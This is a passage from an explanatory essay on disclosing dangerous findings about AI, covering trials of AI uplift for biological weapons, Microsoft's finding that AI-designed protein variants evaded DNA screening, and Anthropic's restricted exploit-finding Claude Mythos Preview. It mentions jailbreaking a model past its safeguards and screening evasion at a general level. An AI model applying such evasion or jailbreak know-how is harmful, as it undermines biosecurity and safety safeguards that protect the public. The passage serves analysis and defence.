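In 2024, a group of prominent scientists faced a different decision, because the danger they had identified did not exist yet. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and researchers might one day build "mirror" bacteria from molecules with the opposite handedness. Amodei explains in his essay that nothing alive might be able to digest such organisms, so they could spread uncontrollably and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. The scientists published a letter warning about research that could lead to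 mirror bacteria, and an accompanying report concluded that somebody could plausibly create them within one to a few decades. Amodei stresses that both the feasibility and the effects are still very uncertain.

Telling the world about a possible way to end all life is a clear example of an idea hazard. But the people most likely to create mirror bacteria were well-meaning researchers, because mirror molecules might make medicines that last longer in the body. Warning them all privately would be nearly impossible, because nobody could know who might take up the work. Even experts could not yet make the bacteria, so the letter gave attackers nothing they could use soon.

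The Australian government had reasoned similarly in 2001, when researchers trying to control mice accidentally made a mouse virus that killed vaccinated animals. Critics feared the paper would help someone modify smallpox. The government thought publishing was safer, partly because another team might otherwise repeat the experiment without realising what it could produce. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, though Lewis and colleagues think disclosure needs a stronger justification when the worst case is so severe.

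Amodei adds that AI much more capable than today's might work out how to make mirror life far sooner and help someone do it. That would use up the lead time that made the public warning fairly safe. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by where the technology is heading as well as what is possible now.

### Which content the argument protects

The information-hazard argument is strongest for the hard steps of a method, which few people know. Lawmakers and voters don't need those steps, so a company can withhold them and keep most of the benefit of speaking about the danger.

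Reporting test results only in general terms avoids most of the risk of publishing them. It doesn't help when a result shows for the first time that some kind of attack is possible, because that fact alone could be an idea hazard, an idea that helps someone cause harm even without the details. A company may have reason to delay publishing such a result, though that reason weakens once the possibility is public knowledge.

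The argument supports withholding risk judgements only when the danger itself would be news to an attacker. The danger from AI and biological weapons has not been news for years, so Bostrom's typology gives very little support to an executive who declines to say how likely an attack is, or how much a government should spend on preventing one.

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices that somebody is hiding it may conclude that it is valuable. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A leader who announces that his company has found something too frightening to describe gives attackers the same reason to look harder, and tells lawmakers less than a plain percentage would.

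## How much can be said about biological misuse without teaching it?

Researchers have already said a good deal about biological misuse. Since early 2024, two AI companies and two outside research groups have run trials to see whether AI models help people with the kind of work a biological weapon would require. All of them reported who took part, what the comparison was and how much difference the model made. The details they withheld were mostly the exact tasks, the marking schemes and the participants' answers.

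### The first trials found little

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advises the government on security, ran one of the earliest such studies. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan. The main experiment had twelve teams, three for each of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had an AI model from the summer of 2023. Teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then rated the feasibility of every plan on a nine-point scale.

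The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. That gap is weak evidence of any effect, because chance would produce one at least as large about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. Nobody wrote a plan good enough to carry out. An extra team skilled at jailbreaking (talking a model past its safeguards) got the highest mark, but judging from the chat logs, it seems to have done well because it read the scientific literature carefully.

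A trial this small could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed a sample ten times as large to confirm one of 0.22. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Other RAND output was less careful. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding flatly that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do not increase the risk of such an attack.

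Mouton and colleagues printed a few excerpts of troubling answers, but reworded the prompts to hide how the teams had obtained them. They also declined to name the two models because they didn't want readers to draw conclusions about a particular product from single examples. But they published every team's score in every scenario. Sceptical readers need those scores most, and it is hard to see what an attacker would do with them.

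OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial from the same month. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions on five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

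Neither result was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. In a footnote, the company conceded that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also warned against relying too heavily on significance. The usual tests are designed to keep researchers from reporting effects that don't exist, but failing to detect a dangerous ability may be much worse.

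OpenAI published one sample task but withheld the rest of the task list and the marking scheme as information hazards. It built each task around a different organism and process, so that no participant could combine the answers into a recipe. It also limited the number of participants, partly because everyone who takes part learns something about biological threats. With only 100 people, the trial could detect only very large effects, so the concern about information hazards weakened the evidence as well as limiting what OpenAI published.

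### Better plans and better exam marks

The results from 2025 were more worrying. In May, Anthropic described the trial that led to stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in that model's system card. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others had Claude models without safeguards. Outside graders gave the internet group's plans an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group's plans 63%.

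Anthropic withheld the plans and the detailed marking scheme. It switched on the stronger protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, saying it had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them but could no longer rule this out.

Götting and colleagues tested the models directly in the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025). They collected 322 questions from virologists about things that go wrong in laboratory work, many with images, to capture practical knowledge that people usually pick up at the bench. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The researchers did not publish the full set of questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the test among the evaluations for the lower of the company's two biological thresholds.

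In contrast to RAND's 2024 trial, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI predicted that its coming models would reach the level it calls "High", though it noted that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent as having reached that level, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

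All of this evidence is about what people and models can write. A good plan or a pass on a hard exam doesn't show that anyone can do the laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

### A laboratory trial with nothing dangerous in it

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory and five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were trained only in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the rest to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters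 off.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on that measure.

The other results look a little better for the models. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

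The trial also had less statistical power than its designers had hoped, because so few people in either group finished. They had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The models tested are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could do.

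Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing. That probably explains much of the gap between the exam marks and the laboratory results, because a beginner may spend a week on a bad answer that an expert could discard.

The trial's choice of tasks is its most useful feature for anyone deciding what to disclose. Hong and colleagues used harmless stand-ins and deliberately made the five tasks unconnected, so that nobody who finished them all would have made anything dangerous. They could therefore publish what each task was, what counted as success, and their analysis code. They only summarised the participants' conversations with the models. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing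 and authorised it.

Stand-ins also make the trial less realistic. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, as a real attacker would. The trial was also not wholly independent of the AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading companies, helped fund it and had a seat on its advisory board.

### What "doubling or tripling" tells a reader

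Amodei's "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" is probably the most quotable figure in this debate. A reader can learn from it that Anthropic measured something and found an effect in the worrying direction, that the effect was neither trivial nor a hundredfold, and that the company took it seriously enough to change how it released a product.

However, the figure is a ratio, and Amodei doesn't give the baseline it multiplies. To use invented numbers, if an untrained person who tries to make a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of success, tripling it gives three in a million. If the chance is one in a hundred, tripling it gives three in a hundred. The ratio is the same, but the two cases need very different policies.

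To check the claim, someone would need to know several things that the essay leaves out.

| What a checker needs | What the essay gives | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | "Several relevant areas" | A general description would not. The exact questions and correct answers could. |
| The comparison group | Nothing | No |
| The number and background of participants | Nothing | No |
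| The uncertainty | The word "perhaps" | No |
| The chance of success without AI | Nothing | Hardly, though a high figure might encourage someone |
| The model and its safeguards | Models of mid-2025, with Claude Opus 4 named | A little, if it pointed to an unprotected model |

Most of the missing detail is harmless, and the best evidence is that Anthropic had already published much of it. Amodei doesn't identify the measurements behind his figure, but he links it to the release of Opus 4, and the ratio in that model's planning trial, about 2.5, falls between two and three. If that trial is his source, the system card included the type of task, the comparison group and the sample size eight months before the essay appeared.

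They would also have had grounds to question his phrase "likelihood of success", because the trial only measured marks for written plans. A plan that earns 63% isn't necessarily two and a half times as likely to work as one that earns 25%, since both might fail at the same missing step. The groups were small too. In a group of ten, one participant scoring 80% instead of 20% raises the average by six points. If that happened in the internet group, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 2.

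Hong and colleagues' range of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with a doubling but not a tripling. This suggests that the effect was larger on paper than in a laboratory, at least for beginners using that summer's models, but it doesn't refute Amodei, because the two trials measured different things. Readers can see this only because both sets of researchers published their numbers.

### Can anyone test the claim?

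In 2023 critics had much less evidence to examine. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, reviewed the research that policy papers cited when they called for limits on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. Much of it showed that a model could produce worrying information, but not that the user would have failed to find that information in a textbook or through a search engine. Without that comparison, the research could not establish that the models added any danger.

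In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked researchers to estimate marginal risk, meaning the extra risk a model adds beyond what existing technology allows. They said a proper case should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of what the model adds, consider how hard the new risk would be to defend against, and state its assumptions. They found that the research on biological weapons did not meet this standard.

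Anthropic's statements from that year can fairly be criticized. Amodei didn't tell the Senate which of the steps missing from Google a model could fill in, so an outsider who doubted him could not look for them. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips for biological threats were "already just a quick internet search away". Amodei maintains in his essay that Google never had everything. Both statements could be right, since a lot of material may be online while a few essential pieces are missing. But nobody can settle the matter in public by listing the missing pieces, because a company ought to withhold that list.

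The companies have good reason to keep their test materials private. A marking scheme for a weapons task has to record the correct steps, so it is close to a set of instructions. A transcript may be worse, because it could record the patient coaching that Amodei fears most. OpenAI warned its participants that what they produced could aid an adversary even if every piece of it came from open sources, because they would have done the work of collecting it. Test questions published online may also end up in the next model's training data, and its score on them would then mean very little.

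This reply doesn't extend to the rest of the study, because a company can describe its comparison group without printing any of the questions. The comparison provides much of the evidence that naming the steps would. If people with the internet alone do just as well as people with a model, then either the model has no important information beyond what is online, or it fails to convey it. If they do much worse, the model is adding something, and readers can learn that without learning what it adds.

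Sceptics wanted trials to compare people using a model with people using only the internet, and researchers have largely done this. RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hong and colleagues all included an internet-only group. Both the 2024 trials and the laboratory trial suggest the sceptics were right that a model can give impressive answers without making people more capable. But the planning trial for Opus 4 found a large difference between people using the model and the internet-only group. Outsiders still can't check a company's marking or repeat a trial using the actual dangerous tasks.

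### The newest system cards ask for more trust

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

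Mowshowitz quotes the system card's biological results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants, including teams of specialists, used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria rather than people) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

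These disclosures are useful, and none of them teaches a method. But they are weaker evidence than a trial with a comparison group, because they rest on what graders and participants believe would have happened without the model. Such beliefs are unreliable. Over the weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, participants without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI grew less convinced that it helped.

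Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards in detail, agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach the higher of its two biological thresholds, but he objects that nobody outside the company can tell what would reach it. The numbers went up, Anthropic decided they hadn't gone up enough, and he wants to know what number would have changed that decision. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to this threshold, which covers novel biological and chemical weapons, among the changes to the company's safety policy.

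It is reasonable to ask a company what test result would make it tighten its safeguards, and information hazards are no reason to refuse. An attacker gains nothing from learning that the company would act if expert teams reached, say, 6 out of 10 for feasibility. A company may have other reasons to withhold a number, but it could state them. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it didn't know what size of effect would be dangerous, and a company that names a number too early may have to defend a bad one.

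### How Microsoft published a hole in DNA screening

Researchers at Microsoft faced a harder problem than how to report a score, because they had found a way round an existing defence.

The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders mostly compares each order with known sequences of concern. AI protein design tools can produce a new sequence that should fold into much the same shape as an existing protein and perhaps do the same job. This is like paraphrasing a paragraph to get it past a plagiarism checker. In 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, set out to test whether such sequences would get past the screening software.

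The researchers used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening programs. The programs did not reliably catch them. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so it could only predict which variants would still work, and many probably would not.

The team first alerted the US government and the makers of the screening software in confidence, as a security researcher reports a flaw to a software company before publishing it. Over about ten months, Microsoft worked with screening developers, DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists on repairs, and developers put updated versions into use. The updated tools caught on average about 97% of the variants judged most likely to keep their function.

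The full account appeared only after that, when *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues) in October 2025. The paper describes the weakness, the general approach, the test results and the improvement after the repairs, but leaves out the sensitive data and some of the code.

The usual problem with withholding material is that other scientists can't check the work. Microsoft and *Science* addressed this by giving the withheld material to an outside nonprofit that works on DNA screening, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, and experts review who they are and what they intend to do. Those who are approved sign an agreement that, among other things, requires them to keep the material confidential. IBBIS sorts the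 material by hazard level, so an applicant need not receive everything. Microsoft also gave IBBIS money to keep the arrangement going. The terms allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and to pass it to another custodian if IBBIS closes.

This answers a large part of the critics' objection. The authors no longer decide alone who may check their work, and a rival or a sceptic with a legitimate purpose can apply. The arrangement still depends on IBBIS judging applicants well. Someone with a good reason to ask may be turned away for lacking the right credentials, which was also a worry about the list of approved recipients in the bird flu dispute.

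Even after the repair, about 3% of the most worrying variants got through, and design tools keep improving. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the patched tools still failed too often. Better screening tools also don't help if a company doesn't use them.

The method suited this problem partly because the flaw could be repaired and fairly few people were in a position to repair it. An AI company that finds its model can coach a novice can add safeguards to that model and warn other developers, but it can't change the underlying biology and has no similar patch to send to every hospital and vaccine maker. That may justify keeping the details private for longer than Microsoft did. It doesn't explain withholding a summary like the one Microsoft published, which gave the number of proteins tested, how well the defences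 had worked and how much still got past them.

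## What changes when the danger is a software flaw that can be fixed?

Microsoft's researchers borrowed their approach to the DNA screening flaw from computer security, where researchers have for decades kept dangerous information secret for a while and then published it. They call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its makers never intended, such as reveal a stranger's password.

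Someone who finds a flaw begins by reporting it privately to the software's maintainers, who may be a large company or a few volunteers. The maintainers then have a set time, commonly 90 days, to check the flaw, write a fix (a patch) and send it out to users. The finder then publishes the details, and normally does so even if the maintainers miss the deadline.

### Why there is a deadline

The deadline is a compromise in a long-running argument about when to disclose flaws. Supporters of full disclosure would publish every flaw immediately, so that users could switch off the faulty program, other researchers could check the claim, and the maker couldn't pretend that nothing was wrong. Criminals may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy mainly keeps their victims from finding out.

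Supporters of delay reply that most users can't protect themselves until a patch exists. A hospital can't switch off its records system because of a bug report, so publishing a flaw immediately mostly helps attackers. But if the person who found the flaw promises never to publish it, the software maker loses its main reason to fix it quickly.

A patch strengthens the case for speaking. In the rule from the worked example, speaking is better when it reduces the damage (g) by more than it raises the chance of an attack (r). Before a patch exists, g is close to zero for most users. Once there is a patch, publicity leads people to install it, so g rises. Meanwhile r falls, because attackers can work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, even if the finder publishes nothing.

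A company that withholds details of a software flaw can say how long it will do so, and outsiders can check whether it kept its word. Companies that withhold dangerous biological information seldom set an end date, because there is usually no fix to wait for.

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published that day, reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser, then build exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it to look for serious flaws overnight, and by morning they had a complete exploit.

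In the post, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already patched. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic also said it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades.

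Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners. Roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

The stated reason was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would use them carelessly or maliciously. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, but thought attackers could gain the advantage first if AI companies released the models carelessly.

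Anthropic was therefore withholding both the details of particular flaws and the model that had found them. Each flaw would stop being very dangerous some time after it was patched, so its details only had to be withheld until then, but there was no similar end point for the model. Anthropic said it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

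More than 99% of the flaws had no patch in April, so the post mostly described them without naming the software. Carlini and colleagues fully described a few that maintainers had fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. As a harmless substitute for the attacks they couldn't show, they gave the model a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. The post explains two of these exploits, both for flaws that had been patched for over a year.

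An old flaw is a weaker test of a model than a new one, because the model may have already read about it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that in a few cases Mythos Preview referred to published explanations of how to exploit the flaw. They also admit that withholding information made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

### Proving a secret without telling it

To make up for this, Anthropic published 15 hash commitments. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can repeat the calculation and check that the code matches.

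You can work through a toy version with pencil and paper. You number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and start with the number of a word's first letter. For each further letter, you multiply the running total by 37, add the letter's number and keep only the last three digits. For GATE, you start at 7. Adding the A gives 7 × 37 + 1 = 260, adding the T gives 9,640 (keep 640), and adding the E gives 23,685 (keep 685).

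Suppose a locksmith discovers that anyone can open the school gate without a key. She tells the school and pins the number 685, calculated from a word she keeps secret, to the village noticeboard. A month later, when the gate has a new lock, she reveals that the word was GATE. Her neighbours repeat the calculation and get 685, so they know she had the word all along. If her original word had been SHED and she had later claimed it was GATE, the number on the board would have been 548.

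The toy code is easy to beat. It has only 1,000 possible values, so many words share each one, and a burglar could try GATE, SHED and DOOR until one matched. Anthropic used a version of SHA-3, a public standard, for which the number of possible codes is 68 digits long. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from such a code or to find two documents that share one. Nobody could guess the document the way a burglar guesses a word, either, because it is a full technical report or a piece of attack code.

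Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, and that "they could be empty". Even after Anthropic opens one, someone with the right skills has to check that the flaw is real and serious.

A commitment also doesn't show that a list is complete or fairly chosen. A company could publish coded claims of flaws in many programs, wait for someone else to find a flaw in one of them, and then reveal only that claim. Readers should therefore count the claims the company never reveals, and notice how few it published in total. Fifteen documents, at least two of which concern the same flaw, can't establish that Anthropic had found thousands of flaws.

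Anthropic promised to open each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which meant 20 August at the latest for any flaw reported by the day of the post. The post doesn't give the reporting dates, so outsiders can't tell exactly when each one is due to be opened. As of a July copy of the post, Anthropic had opened none of them.

In May Anthropic added a much larger public ledger of hashes, which held 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry starts as a hash and a date, gains a severity rating once the maintainers have the report, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its hash stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. Because the company can't quietly delete its failures, it can't post hashes for many guesses and then show only the correct ones.

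The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day the company calculated or first listed the hash. A hash only proves that a document existed by the time outsiders first saw the hash. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that the company did not update the ledger between 22 May and early September. An entry dated July that first appeared in September would therefore prove only that the document existed by September.

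One of the April commitments concerned a flaw in an unnamed program for running virtual machines, the simulated computers on which cloud services depend. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed a published, high-severity flaw in Firecracker, a program of that kind. It may well be the same flaw. Opening the commitment, by releasing the original document, would let anyone hash the document and check in seconds.

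### The suspicion that it was advertising

Critics soon suggested that the secrecy was a sales pitch, as people had about OpenAI's delayed release of its GPT-2 model in 2019. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who said that it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model for themselves. *Cartel or Not?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argued that the marketing department had taken over. It objected that Anthropic had judged its own evidence, controlled the disclosures and paid for the consortium, and that the partners vouching for the model depended on Anthropic for access to it. Another post on the blog, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, complained that only seven of the system card's 244 pages supported the claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

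Keeping quiet about unpatched flaws is poor evidence of showmanship, since any responsible finder would do the same. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) described the restriction as in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged. Withholding the tool is much less common, and the critics have a stronger case there. A partner that wants to keep its access to the model has a reason not to criticize it.

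Schneier also objected that one company was deciding which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first. That objection would stand even if every claim about the model were true. If the company overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed would have had no say in the decision.

Anthropic's post includes details that an advertisement would probably leave out. It reports that, after several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely. It also describes one of its showcase discoveries, a flaw in a widely used video library, as not critical and hard to turn into an attack. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video about the model had drawn complaints of alarmism, gave a more tentative reply. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at 50/50 on the question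 in the title.

### Testing the model without seeing the flaws

Outsiders could test the model's capabilities without knowing the secret flaws. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran Mythos Preview on its own exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a "step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. The largest gains came in simulated attacks with many steps.

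In their first evaluation, AISI's researchers couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported. A month later, they tested a newer version on their two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI model has to break into and take over. The newer version completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

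In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding flaws and building exploits as separate skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

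Epoch AI also said that some people had seen little difference between the two models because they had used scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version partners received in April. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to show differences between the best models.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded high and critical flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a published flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large program.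 Still, AISLE could run this check only because Anthropic had published some examples.

At first, the model found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems better than the tools the project had used before.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that its clearest advance was in developing exploits. This supports Anthropic's stated reason for restricting the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that the jump in this ability was one of the main motives for the restriction. The thousands of flaws the model found made a better headline, but they were a weaker reason to restrict it if older models could have found many of them too.

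### The record by November

The record of which flaws Anthropic reported and which ones maintainers fixed is now long enough to compare with the April claims. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the figures for May, and Anthropic's dashboard gives the figures for November. Both sets of figures cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos.

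| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by outside firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, judged the same data more harshly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger, against 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes were new since September. Garrity wrote in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) that the thin evidence at launch had made him wonder about an "overhyped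 marketing campaign".

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's count with the dashboard and found that both numbers were correct. Garrity counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic's 629 includes every patch it knows of, even if the maintainers never answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of how many flaws people have repaired. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives about 0.6%, is unfair to Anthropic because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest, since it sells vulnerability data and ended its post by advertising its products.

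Anthropic has had trouble checking its findings fast enough. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By November it had sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything.

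This helps explain two figures that seem to conflict. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that rate covers only the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed. At curl, Daniel Stenberg received 45 reports in a later batch. Of the 34 he had been through, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a verdict. A flaw also counts toward the 94.2% if somebody else had already reported it. That is reasonable for measuring whether the model can spot flaws, but maintainers gain nothing from hearing about the same flaw twice.

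The April claims look weakest on severity. Carlini and colleagues had experts review 198 reports, and the experts agreed exactly with the model's severity grade in 89% of them. If that rate held for the rest, Carlini and colleagues wrote, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. The November dashboard shows almost the same agreement, 88%, across 1,868 findings reviewed by outside firms, but most of that agreement is on lower grades. Claude rated 302 of these findings critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them.

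The firms rated 189 findings critical and 1,222 high, including some that Claude had graded lower. These totals will probably grow, because the ledger contains only part of what Anthropic has found. Still, seven months after the announcement, the published record listed fewer than 200 confirmed critical flaws, compared with the more than a thousand projected in the post. Maintainers, who know their own software best, may be stricter than the firms. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude graded 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those grades to 51.3%.

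The claim to have found thousands of real flaws has held up well. The firms that confirmed 6,009 of them work for Anthropic, but the dashboard also lists published flaws in projects such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, nginx and the Linux kernel, whose maintainers have no reason to flatter the company. The claim about every major operating system and browser is harder to check, because Windows isn't open source and partners such as Microsoft can patch flaws they find in their own products without telling anyone.

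Some partners have published figures. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Anthropic described this as more than ten times the number Mozilla had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

Garrity also argues that people exaggerated the danger, since attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws he has traced to Anthropic. But attackers should rarely get to use a flaw that defenders find and patch first, so the low number could also mean that the defense worked. It is little evidence of what would have happened if attackers had had the model in April.

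Anthropic has also loosened its restriction on the model. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. In October the company merged the programme into a system with three levels of access, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. By November anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, the safeguarded version of the newest Mythos model.

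### Why the secrets are getting shorter

On 16 November Anthropic cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, 2026, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*). The old deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay private for a long time because nobody else was likely to find it. Zorz (2026) explained in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI makes this assumption much less safe.

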